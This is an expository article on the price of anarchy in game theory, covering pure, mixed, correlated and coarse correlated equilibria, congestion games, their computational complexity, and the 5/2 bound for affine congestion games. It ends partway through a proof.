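# Correlated equilibria and the correlated price of anarchy: when bounds for pure Nash equilibria extend to mixed and coordinated play

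## What is the price of anarchy, and why look beyond pure Nash equilibria?

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members each act in their own interest. It is the ratio of the total cost in a game's worst equilibrium to the lowest total cost that any combination of choices could achieve. A ratio of 1 means that selfish behaviour does no damage, while a ratio of 2 means that the players can end up in an equilibrium with twice the lowest possible total cost. In road traffic, the usual example, each driver picks the quickest route available and ignores the delay this causes to everyone else, so total travel time can be higher than if a planner assigned the routes.

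The price of anarchy depends on which kind of equilibrium is meant. Much of the research concerns pure Nash equilibria, in which each player settles on a single action. But people also randomise, follow a traffic service's advice, or keep adjusting their choices from one day to the next. Some bounds for pure equilibria still hold under all of this behaviour, while others fail as soon as players randomise.

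### Games, equilibria and the ratio

A cost-minimisation game has players $i = 1, \dots, k$. Each player $i$ chooses a strategy $s_i$ from a set $S_i$, and the list of choices $s = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$ is an outcome. Player $i$ then pays a cost $C_i(s)$, which depends on everybody's choices, and wants that cost to be low. The social cost is the sum

$$C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i(s),$$

and the optimum $s^*$ is an outcome where this sum is lowest. No player is aiming at $s^*$; it serves only as the benchmark.

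Write $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except player $i$. A unilateral deviation is a change by one player, from $s_i$ to some $s'_i$, while $s_{-i}$ stays fixed. An outcome $s$ is a pure Nash equilibrium if no such change helps the player who makes it:

$$C_i(s) \le C_i(s'_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } s'_i \in S_i.$$

In a mixed Nash equilibrium each player draws a strategy at random from a probability distribution $\sigma_i$ of its own, independently of the others, and no player can lower its expected cost by deviating:

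$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[C_i(s)] \le \mathbb{E}_{s_{-i} \sim \sigma_{-i}}[C_i(s'_i, s_{-i})].$$

We only need to check deviations to fixed strategies, because the expected cost of a random deviation is an average of the expected costs of fixed ones. A pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium in which every player puts probability 1 on one strategy.

For a given kind of equilibrium, the price of anarchy of a game is the largest (expected) social cost of any equilibrium of that kind, divided by $C(s^*)$. For a class of games, it is the largest such ratio in the class. An upper bound applies to every equilibrium of that kind, so nobody has to predict which one the players will reach, as Roughgarden notes in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015).

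The numerator of the price of anarchy is a maximum over a set of equilibria. Enlarging the set adds candidates for the worst case and removes none, so the ratio can rise but not fall. An upper bound for mixed equilibria therefore also holds for pure ones. The converse is sometimes false, so extending a bound from pure to mixed equilibria requires a proof.

### Two players and two links

Suppose two players each send one unit of traffic over either link A or link B. Each player's cost is the number of players on the link they use.

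| Player 1 | Player 2 | $C_1(s)$ | $C_2(s)$ | $C(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A | B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When the players share a link, either one can cut its cost from 2 to 1 by moving. When they are on different links, moving would raise a player's cost from 1 to 2. So the pure Nash equilibria are the two outcomes with separate links. Their social cost is 2, which is optimal, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1.

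Now suppose each player tosses a fair coin to choose a link. Whichever link player 1 picks, player 2 is on it with probability 1/2, so player 1's expected cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = \tfrac32$. This cost is the same on both links, so player 1 cannot gain by deviating, and the same holds for player 2. The coin tosses therefore form a mixed Nash equilibrium with expected social cost 3.

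There are no other equilibria. If player 1 chooses A with probability $p$, player 2's expected cost is $1 + p$ on A and $2 - p$ on B, and these are equal only at $p = \tfrac12$. For any other $p$, player 2 strictly prefers one link, and player 1's best reply is then to take the other with certainty. The price of anarchy for mixed equilibria is therefore $3/2$. In this game, the bound of 1 holds for pure equilibria but does not extend to mixed ones.

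This small game and the measure itself both date from *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999). The paper proposed the ratio with the Internet in mind, where users and service providers act without a central authority. Computer scientists already used one ratio for how much worse an algorithm does because it lacks information about the future, and another for how much worse it does because it lacks computing power. The new ratio was to measure how much worse a system does because it lacks coordination. It compares the optimum with the worst equilibrium, whereas earlier work had mostly used the best equilibrium, which presupposes that something steers the players towards it.

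They used the two coin-tossing players to show that the ratio on two identical links can reach $3/2$, then proved that it is never higher, for any number of players with any amounts of traffic. They measured the overall cost as the expected load of the busier link, whereas the calculation above adds up the players' costs, but both give $3/2$ in the two-player game. They included randomised equilibria from the start, and in that game all of the loss comes from randomising. They called the measure the "coordination ratio". The term "price of anarchy" came a little later, and they adopted it in the journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009).

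### Congestion games and their potential function

The two-link game belongs to a large class called congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced. A congestion game has a finite set $E$ of resources, such as the roads of a network. Each strategy is a set of resources, such as the roads along one route. If $x_e$ players use resource $e$, each of them incurs a cost $c_e(x_e)$ for it, where $c_e$ is nonnegative and nondecreasing. A player's total cost is the sum of these costs over the resources it uses.

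Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The proof rests on one function of the outcome, the potential:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{e \in E} \big( c_e(1) + c_e(2) + \dots + c_e(x_e) \big).$$

Suppose the users of each resource arrive one by one, and each incurs the resource's cost at the moment of arrival. $\Phi$ is the sum of these costs over all resources. When player $i$ switches strategy, $\Phi$ loses the last term $c_e(x_e)$ on every resource the player leaves, which was the player's cost there, and gains $c_e(x_e + 1)$ on every resource the player joins, which is the player's new cost there. So the change in $\Phi$ equals the change in player $i$'s own cost. Because there are finitely many outcomes, $\Phi$ is lowest at one of them, where no player can lower its cost by moving. If players make improving moves one at a time, each move lowers $\Phi$, so the process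 has to stop, and it can only stop at a pure equilibrium.

*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) contains a network that makes a good test case. Three players travel from S to T through X, Y or both. Each road has a cost per player for one, two or three users: 2, 3 or 5 from S to X; 4, 6 or 7 from S to Y; 1, 2 or 8 from X to Y; 2, 3 or 6 from X to T; and 1, 5 or 6 from Y to T. From the starting position in the first row, two improving moves lead to an equilibrium.

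| Routes of players 1, 2, 3 | Their costs | $C(s)$ | $\Phi(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SXYT, SXT, SYT | 9, 5, 9 | 23 | 18 |
| SXYT, SXT, SXT | 7, 8, 8 | 23 | 17 |
| SYT, SXT, SXT | 5, 6, 6 | 17 | 15 |

Player 3 moves first and saves 1, so the potential falls by 1. The social cost stays the same because player 1 also saves 2 and player 2 loses 3. Then player 1 moves and saves 2, so the potential falls by 2. Fabrikant and colleagues remark that $\Phi$ has no intuitive reading as social welfare, and the middle row illustrates this. The potential guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and the price of anarchy measures how costly that equilibrium can be.

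### Why a bound for pure equilibria alone is weak

A bound for pure Nash equilibria is informative only if the players reach such an equilibrium. Roughgarden gives three reasons why they might not: the game may have none, finding one may be computationally intractable, or the players may fail to coordinate on one of several.

Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, since every fixed choice has a winning reply. Games only slightly more general than those covered by Rosenthal's theorem can also lack one. In a weighted congestion game, players can have different weights, as lorries and cars do, and a resource's cost depends on the total weight using it. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) constructs a family of these games without pure equilibria, the smallest of which have two players. In one two-player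 example, a heavy player has weight 1 and a light player has weight 1/2. Resources $a_0$ and $b_0$ cost $x$ at total weight $x$, while $a_1$ and $b_1$ cost $0.45x^2$. The heavy player must take both $a$'s or both $b$'s, and the light player must take $a_0$ with $b_1$ or $b_0$ with $a_1$.

The two players always share exactly one resource, from either the linear pair or the quadratic pair. The heavy player's cost is 1.95 if they share a linear resource and 2.0125 if they share a quadratic one, so it prefers to share a linear one. The light player's cost is 1.6125 in the linear case and 1.5125 in the quadratic case, so it prefers to share a quadratic one. Either player can change which kind they share by switching alone, so one of them always wants to switch, and the four outcomes form an endless cycle.

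The heavy player gains only about 3 per cent by switching, which may be too little to make switching worthwhile, but the possible gains grow as the cost functions get steeper. For polynomial costs of degree $d$, Christodoulou and colleagues exhibit games in which, at every outcome, some player can cut its cost by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}/\ln d$. They also prove that deciding whether a weighted game has even an approximate pure equilibrium, with a tolerance below that factor, is NP-complete. The pure price of anarchy is undefined for a game with no pure equilibrium, so a theorem that bounds it holds only vacuously for that game. Mixed equilibria avoid this problem because, as John Nash proved, every finite game has at least one.

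Even when a pure equilibrium exists, finding it may take too long to be practical. Rosenthal's argument shows that improving moves must end, but it gives no useful limit on how many are needed. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that some congestion games have starting positions from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. They also showed that finding a pure equilibrium in a congestion game is PLS-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. PLS is a class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, and completeness means that a fast method for this problem would yield one for every problem in the class. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* extends the hardness result to approximate equilibria, in which no player can cut its cost by more than a set factor.

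These are worst-case results, and pure equilibria are easy to find in many congestion games. When all players travel between the same two points of a network, Fabrikant and colleagues find one efficiently by minimising $\Phi$ as a flow problem. But a prediction for a whole class of games has to cover the hard ones too, and it is awkward to predict that players will reach an equilibrium that a computer might take impractically long to find.

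Allowing randomisation helps less with computing equilibria than with guaranteeing that they exist. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding any Nash equilibrium of a congestion game, pure or mixed, is complete for the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD, the latter being the class associated with computing mixed equilibria in general. Correlated equilibria, in which a mediator gives each player private advice, are much easier to compute, which is a large part of their appeal.

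The last difficulty arises even when a game has several equilibria that are easy to find. The two-link game has two pure equilibria, which are mirror images, so the players have no reason to favour either. Suppose they cannot communicate and, because their positions are identical, each chooses A with the same probability $p$. They collide with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least 1/2, so the expected social cost is at least 3. They achieve this minimum by tossing fair coins independently, but it is still 50% higher than the social cost of either pure equilibrium.

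Repetition should help two players, since once they land on different links, neither has a reason to move again. It is less simple with more players. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 people choose repeatedly between a main road and a smaller side road. The working paper by Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour*, puts the equilibrium at 12 on the main road and 6 on the side road, but there are 18,564 ways to decide which six take the side road. The average numbers on the two roads were close to the equilibrium, but the numbers kept fluctuating until the end of the sessions.

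We can conclude very little about costs from the averages, even when they match the pure equilibrium. In the two-link game, players who toss coins also put one user on each link on average, but their expected total cost is 3 instead of 2. When both users choose the same link, the cost on that link rises by more than the cost on the empty link falls.

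## What is a correlated equilibrium?

In a correlated equilibrium, a random device picks an outcome and privately advises each player which strategy to play, and no player can gain by ignoring the advice while the others follow theirs. Unlike in a mixed equilibrium, the players' strategies need not be independent. In the two-link game, for example, players who toss separate coins collide half the time, but a single toss that both can see could send them to different links every time.

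A traffic light is an everyday device of this kind. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) illustrates it with a game between two cars.

### The crossing game

Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, and each driver chooses Stop or Go. A driver who stops has a cost of 1, whatever the other driver does. A driver who goes has a cost of 0 if the other stops and 6 if the other also goes.

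| Car 1 | Car 2 | $C_1(s)$ | $C_2(s)$ | $C(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | Go | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop | Stop | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Go | Go | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The optimal cost is 1, which occurs when exactly one car goes. The two outcomes where this happens are also the only pure Nash equilibria, because if both cars stop or both go, either driver would do better by switching alone.

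The game has one more equilibrium, which is mixed. If car 2 goes with probability $q$, going costs car 1 an average of $6q$ and stopping costs it 1, so car 1 randomises only when $q = \tfrac16$. When both cars go with probability 1/6, each has an expected cost of 1, and the expected social cost is 2, twice the optimum. About 70 per cent of the excess comes from both cars stopping, which happens with probability 25/36, and the rest comes from crashes, which happen with probability 1/36.

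A traffic light does better by picking one of the two pure equilibria at random, each with probability 1/2. A driver with a green light knows the other has a red one, so going costs 0 and stopping costs 1. A driver with a red light knows the other is about to go, so stopping costs 1 and going costs 6. Both drivers therefore obey the light, and the social cost is always 1. Independent choices cannot produce this pattern, because two drivers who each go half of the time independently would crash a quarter of the time.

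### Private advice

The general definition replaces the light with a trusted mediator. The mediator draws an outcome $s$ from a joint distribution $\sigma$ that all the players know, and tells each player $i$ only its own strategy $s_i$. The player can follow this advice or ignore it. The distribution $\sigma$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every strategy $s_i$ the mediator might recommend and every alternative $s'_i$,

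$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s) \mid s_i] \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s'_i, s_{-i}) \mid s_i].$$

Both sides are conditional on $s_i$ because the advice is also information: it tells player $i$ something about what the others have heard.

Advice can be much worse than a traffic light's and still be worth following. Suppose the mediator sends car 1 alone with probability 5/11, car 2 alone with probability 5/11, and both cars with probability 1/11. A driver who hears Stop knows that the other is going, and stops. A driver who hears Go knows that the other car stops with probability 5/6 and goes with probability 1/6. Going then has an expected cost of $\tfrac16 \cdot 6 = 1$, the same as stopping, so the driver has no reason to disobey. The expected social cost is $\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot 1 + \tfrac1{11}\cdot 12 = 2$. Each driver's advice must be private, because two drivers who could see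 each other's advice would never both go.

No sensible planner would give such advice. But the price of anarchy concerns the worst equilibrium, so a bound has to cover it.

The concept goes back to Aumann (1974), *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, which does not use a mediator. Instead, each player observes a random event, perhaps only in part, and chooses a strategy based on what they see. A deck of five red cards, five blue cards and one white card would reproduce the crash-prone advice. Someone draws a card at random and tells driver 1 only whether it is red and driver 2 only whether it is blue. Driver 1 stops if the card is red and otherwise goes, while driver 2 stops if it is blue and otherwise goes. If the card is white, both drivers enter the crossing.

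Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, adopted the version with recommendations and showed that the two definitions produce the same distributions over outcomes. This is because if Go is a driver's best choice after each observation that leads them to go, then Go is also best on average over those observations, so a driver who hears only "Go" would still comply. According to Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, Rosenthal was the first to use the term "correlated equilibrium", also in 1974.

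The same averaging argument gives a reason to expect correlated equilibria even when nobody is coordinating the players. Suppose the players start with the same probabilities for everything that might happen, including one another's choices. They then receive different information, and each picks the strategy with the lowest expected cost given what it knows. Aumann proved that the resulting distribution over outcomes is always a correlated equilibrium. This result depends heavily on the shared starting probabilities, called a common prior. Without them, the conclusion becomes very weak. For example, Aumann describes a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and yet both players expect to win 3.

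Forges and Ray review laboratory experiments that test whether people follow such advice. In one, by Duffy and Feltovich, subjects played a game of chicken, which has the same structure as the crossing. They followed about 75 per cent of recommendations when the device was a correlated equilibrium and 53 per cent when it was not. So they distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, but often disobeyed even when doing so could not raise their expected payoff.

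### The definition as linear inequalities

Multiplying both sides of the definition by the probability of the advice $s_i$ removes the conditioning. A distribution $\sigma$ is a correlated equilibrium exactly when, for every player $i$ and every pair of strategies $j, j' \in S_i$,

$$\sum_{s_{-i}} \sigma(j, s_{-i})\, C_i(j, s_{-i}) \le \sum_{s_{-i}} \sigma(j, s_{-i})\, C_i(j', s_{-i}).$$

The costs are fixed numbers, so these inequalities are linear in the unknown probabilities. In the crossing game, let $a$ be the probability that only car 1 goes, $b$ that only car 2 goes, $c$ that both go and $d$ that both stop. When car 1 hears Go, obeying contributes $6c$ to its expected cost and stopping would contribute $a + c$. When it hears Stop, obeying contributes $b + d$ and going would contribute $6b$. With the matching conditions for car 2, the inequalities simplify to

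$$5c \le a, \qquad 5c \le b, \qquad d \le 5a, \qquad d \le 5b.$$

In words, crashes must be rare compared with how often each car goes alone. Occasions when both cars wait are also limited relative to how often each goes alone, but this limit is much looser.

Correlated equilibria are defined by linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, and any weighted average of them is also a correlated equilibrium. In the crossing game this set has five corners, and every correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of these corners.

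| Corner | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Expected $C(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 always goes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car 2 always goes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 5/36 | 5/36 | 1/36 | 25/36 | 2 |
| Crash-prone advice | 5/11 | 5/11 | 1/11 | 0 | 2 |
| Overcautious advice | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 5/7 | 12/7 |

The traffic light is the average of the first two rows. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no correlated equilibrium has a cost above 2.

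A quicker proof avoids listing the corners. Each driver can always stop, at a cost of 1 whatever the other does. Following the advice must do at least as well as always stopping, so each driver's expected cost is at most 1 and their total is at most 2. This proof compares each player's equilibrium cost with its cost under one fixed deviation.

The crash-prone advice also cannot be reproduced by a lottery over Nash equilibria, because such a lottery produces a crash at most once in 36 times, whereas the mediator causes one in every 11. In other games, correlated equilibria that are not such lotteries can give better outcomes than any Nash equilibrium. Aumann gives a version of chicken in which players want high payoffs. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does; if only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator who picks one of the three outcomes without a crash,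 with probability 1/3 each, gives each player 5 on average. The total of 10 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium, where it is at most $9\tfrac13$. No such improvement is possible in the crossing game, because its pure equilibria are already optimal.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A weaker condition results if players have to decide before they hear the advice. Each player either agrees to do whatever the mediator says or commits to one fixed strategy. A distribution $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by opting out:

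$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s)] \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s'_i, s_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } s'_i \in S_i.$$

The idea comes from Moulin and Vial's *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978), which studied correlation schemes wider than Aumann's. Forges and Ray trace the word "coarse" to a 2004 book by Young. Some authors call the same set of distributions the Hannan set, after James Hannan's work on repeated decisions.

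Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Summing player $i$'s inequalities for a fixed alternative $s'_i$ over all the advice it might receive gives the coarse inequality for $s'_i$. The converse holds if every player has only two strategies. In the crossing game, a car that commits to Stop changes its behaviour only when it would have heard Go, so the coarse condition for Stop is the same as the correlated condition for hearing Go. The game therefore has the same correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

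With three strategies, the two can differ. Forges and Ray reproduce an example from Moulin and Vial. The entries are again payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top beats Bottom against every column, so a row player who can respond to advice will never play Bottom. Likewise, Left beats Middle in every row, so the column player will never play Middle. Without Bottom and Middle, Top beats Centre, and Left is then the best reply to Top. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore Top with Left, where each player gets 3.

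Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells on the diagonal with equal probability. Each player gets $\tfrac13(3+7+2) = 4$ on average, whereas the best fixed strategy against this distribution yields 8/3. Both players would accept the scheme in advance, so it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player can gain by deviating after hearing the recommendation. A row player who is told to play Bottom knows that the column player has been told to play Right, and can get 4 instead of 2 by switching to Top.

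Coarse correlated equilibrium thus poorly describes players who can reconsider after seeing their advice, unless something commits them to following it. It matters for the price of anarchy mainly because it covers so much behaviour, including the long-run average play produced by many simple learning rules.

### Four kinds of equilibrium, each inside the next

These definitions complete a chain:

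$$\text{pure Nash} \subseteq \text{mixed Nash} \subseteq \text{correlated} \subseteq \text{coarse correlated}.$$

Only the middle inclusion, that every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, still needs an argument. In a mixed equilibrium the players randomise independently, so the strategy a player draws reveals nothing about what the others will play. Every strategy the player uses must also have the lowest expected cost, or it could do better by shifting probability to one that does. So if a mediator drew the player's strategy from the same distribution and announced it, the player would have no reason to deviate. Conversely, a correlated equilibrium in which the players' strategies are independent is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

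Roughgarden gives one game in which every inclusion is strict. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and a resource with $x$ users costs each of them $x$.

In a pure equilibrium, the players use four different resources and each has a cost of 1. At least two resources are always empty, so a player who shared a resource would move to an empty one.

If each player instead picks a resource uniformly at random, independently of the others, the expected number of other players on any resource is $3 \cdot \tfrac16 = \tfrac12$. Every choice then has an expected cost of 3/2, so this is a mixed equilibrium that is not pure.

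A correlated equilibrium need not be mixed. For example, a mediator can draw uniformly from all outcomes in which one resource has two users and two resources have one user each. A player is in the pair half of the time, so its expected cost is 3/2. If it is told to use resource 0, the expected number of other players there is 1/2. The other five resources then have 5/2 players in expectation, or 1/2 each, so moving to any of them would also have an expected cost of 3/2 and the player gains nothing by moving. This equilibrium is not mixed because the four players never all use the same resource, as they sometimes would if they chose independently.

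Finally, suppose the mediator draws only from the outcomes in which the three occupied resources are 0, 2 and 4, or 1, 3 and 5. Following the advice still costs 3/2 on average. A player who commits in advance to resource 1, for example, finds it empty half of the time and has a cost of 1. Otherwise, the player shares it with one other player on average, for an average cost of 2. The overall average is again 3/2, so opting out does not help. But a player who is told "resource 0" can infer that resources 1, 3 and 5 are all empty and move to one of them at a cost of 1. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

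A larger set of equilibria need not have a higher price of anarchy. In the last three examples the expected social cost is 6, against an optimum of 4, and no coarse correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher cost. If the other three players stay where they are, a player's cost averaged over all six resources is always $1 + \tfrac36 = \tfrac32$, because the others add 3/6 on average wherever they are. At least one fixed strategy therefore has an expected cost of 3/2 or less, so no player's expected cost in a coarse correlated equilibrium can exceed 3/2, and the total for the four players cannot exceed 6. The price of anarchy is 1 for pure equilibria and 3/2 for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, even though each kind includes distributions that the previous one leaves out.

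### Why a correlated equilibrium always exists

Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, because Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium and every mixed equilibrium is a correlated one. This proof is roundabout, since it uses a fixed-point argument to show that a system of linear inequalities has a solution. *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Schmeidler, 1989) gives an elementary proof using linear duality and extends the result to infinite games, including some with no Nash equilibrium. *Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina, 2024) presents the argument for coarse correlated equilibria, where it is shortest.

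Coarse correlated equilibria can be described using a zero-sum game between a mediator, who picks an outcome $s$, and a challenger, who picks a player $i$ and a fixed strategy $s'_i$. The challenger wins the amount that player $i$ would have saved by playing $s'_i$ instead, $C_i(s) - C_i(s'_i, s_{-i})$. Both can randomise. If the mediator draws $s$ from a distribution $\sigma$, then $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no choice of $i$ and $s'_i$ gives the challenger positive expected winnings.

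This is a two-player zero-sum game, so by the minimax theorem a player who can randomise loses nothing by moving first. A suitable $\sigma$ therefore exists if the mediator can answer any randomised plan that the challenger announces beforehand.

The mediator can do so by making each player $i$ choose strategies with the same relative frequencies as the challenger proposes them for $i$, independently of the other players. (Players whom the challenger never picks can do anything.) Player $i$'s actual strategy and the proposed replacement then have the same distribution, and neither depends on what the others do. Their expected costs are therefore equal, and the challenger wins 0 on average.

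Suppose the challenger in the crossing game always proposes Stop, and the mediator replies by making both cars stop. This is not an equilibrium, because either driver would gain by going, but the reply only has to defeat that one plan. The minimax theorem guarantees a single distribution that defeats every plan.

For correlated equilibria, the challenger names a player, a piece of advice and a replacement for it. The mediator again draws each player's advice independently, using probabilities that the proposed replacements would leave unchanged, because as much probability flows into each strategy as flows out. These probabilities are a stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between finitely many states, and every such chain has one. The expected savings and losses then cancel as before.

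### Computing one, with few players and with many

If a game is small enough to list every outcome, linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium. The unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma(s)$, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1. With $k$ players and $m$ strategies each, there are also $km(m-1)$ inequalities for correlated equilibria and $km$ for coarse ones. Roughgarden credits Gilboa and Zemel with observing that this takes time polynomial in the number of outcomes. The same method can find a correlated equilibrium with the lowest or highest expected social cost, since that cost is also linear in $\sigma$. In the crossing game, this means minimising or maximising $a + b + 12c + 2d$, which gives a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 2.

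This does not work for Nash equilibria, because they also require the players' choices to be independent, and independence is not a linear condition. The set of Nash equilibria need not even be convex. In the crossing game, the traffic light is the average of the two pure equilibria, but it is not a Nash equilibrium.

The difficulty with many players is the number of outcomes. Fifty players with two strategies each have $2^{50}$ outcomes, more than a quadrillion, although only 100 inequalities constrain the probabilities. Games of this size usually have a compact description. A congestion game can be described by a list of strategies and resource costs, and a graphical game, where each player's cost depends only on a few neighbours in a graph, by a small table for each player. A practical algorithm has to run in time polynomial in the length of that description, so it doesn't have time to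 list the probability of every outcome.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing correlated equilibria in multi-player games*, got around this by turning Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof into an algorithm. They work with the dual problem, in which the unknowns are the challenger's weights, one for each of the 100 inequalities. Each outcome adds one condition, that the challenger must win a positive amount against it. The existence proof shows that no weights meet all the conditions.

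The algorithm nevertheless searches for them with the ellipsoid method, which keeps track of a region that must contain any solution. At each step it tests the centre of the region and cuts part of the region away if the centre breaks a condition. The mediator's reply to the weights at the centre always reveals a broken condition, so the region keeps shrinking, and after polynomially many steps it is too small to contain a solution. By then the mediator's replies together defeat every plan the challenger could make, so some weighted average of the replies is a correlated equilibrium. A small linear programme finds the weights for this average. The method is called "ellipsoid against hope" because the search cannot succeed.

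The algorithm requires a fast way to compute a player's expected cost when everyone randomises independently. According to Roughgarden, this is possible in most of the compactly described games that computer scientists study. In a graphical game, for instance, the computation requires only a sum over the choices of the player's neighbours.

Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar showed that the original algorithm can fail to find an exact correlated equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, fixed this by changing how the algorithm makes its cuts. The equilibrium found by the revised version gives positive probability to only polynomially many outcomes, so it is short enough to write down.

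The algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily the best or worst one, so its output does not determine the price of anarchy. It also handles each player's strategies one by one, and the number of routes through a road network can grow exponentially with the network's size. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* describes the complexity of such cases, including routing games, as a major problem that stayed open for decades. The paper shows that when players choose from a continuous range and have concave quadratic payoffs, finding a correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction mapping, which is the one point left unchanged by a map that shrinks all distances.

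### The correlated price of anarchy and the correlated price of stability

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, carried the price of anarchy over to this setting. For a single game, the correlated price of anarchy compares the worst correlated equilibrium with the optimum, and the correlated price of stability compares the best one with it:

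$$\text{PoA} = \sup_{\sigma} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C(s)]}{C(s^*)}, \qquad \text{PoS} = \inf_{\sigma} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C(s)]}{C(s^*)},$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all correlated equilibria of the game. For a class of games, the price of stability, like the price of anarchy, is the highest value in the class, so it is a guarantee too: in every game of the class, some correlated equilibrium comes at least that close to the optimum.

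Their equilibrium condition requires that no rule $\delta_i$ assigning a strategy to each piece of advice lower player $i$'s expected cost. This is equivalent to the condition above, because the total saving from a rule is the sum of its savings on the separate pieces of advice.

| Game | Pure price of anarchy | Correlated price of anarchy | Correlated price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, two links | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
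| Crossing game | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Four players, six resources | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |

The value 3/2 for the two-link game comes from the averaging argument used for six resources. A player's costs on links A and B always add up to 3, so at least one link has an expected cost of at most 3/2.

A larger set of equilibria can only raise the price of anarchy and can only lower the price of stability. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias point out that the best equilibrium is an especially natural benchmark when a mediator chooses the distribution, since the mediator can pick the lowest-cost one. A traffic engineer who designs the lights at the crossing can achieve a ratio of 1, but someone who knows only that the drivers are responding to some kind of signals, and that none of them could gain by ignoring them, can guarantee no better than 2.

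## Why do pure and correlated equilibria share the bound 5/2 in affine congestion games?

Across the class of congestion games with affine costs, pure and correlated equilibria have the same price of anarchy, 5/2. The worst game in the class has a pure equilibrium whose cost is 5/2 times the optimum, and no correlated equilibrium of any game in the class exceeds that ratio. The two kinds of equilibrium can still differ within a single game. In the two-link game, which belongs to this class, the worst correlated equilibrium has 1.5 times the cost of the worst pure one.

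A resource has an affine cost if $c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$ with $a_e, b_e \ge 0$. On a road, $b_e$ is a fixed travel time and $a_e$ is the delay that each user adds. (Papers on the subject often call these costs linear.) With $x_e$ users on resource $e$, the social cost is

$$C(s) = \sum_{e} x_e\,c_e(x_e) = \sum_{e} \big(a_e x_e^2 + b_e x_e\big).$$

### What was known in 2005

Two papers at the same conference in May 2005 independently established the value 5/2 for pure equilibria. *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) studied networks in which each user sends all of its traffic along one path, and *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) studied congestion games in general. For mixed equilibria, both papers had only the weaker upper bound $(3+\sqrt5)/2$, about 2.618, which left the true value somewhere between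 2.5 and 2.618.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved the bound 5/2 for correlated equilibria, and therefore for mixed ones, in the paper that introduced the correlated price of anarchy. They had already mentioned this result in their conference paper, where they called it surprising.

### The proof, line by line

Let $\sigma$ be a correlated equilibrium and $s^*$ an optimum. Let the random variable $x_e$ be the number of players using resource $e$ in the outcome $s$ that the mediator draws from $\sigma$, and let the constant $x^*_e$ be the number using it in $s^*$.

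**The deviation.** Each player $i$ could ignore all advice and always play $s^*_i$, its strategy in the optimum. In equilibrium this does not help, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s)] \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})].$$

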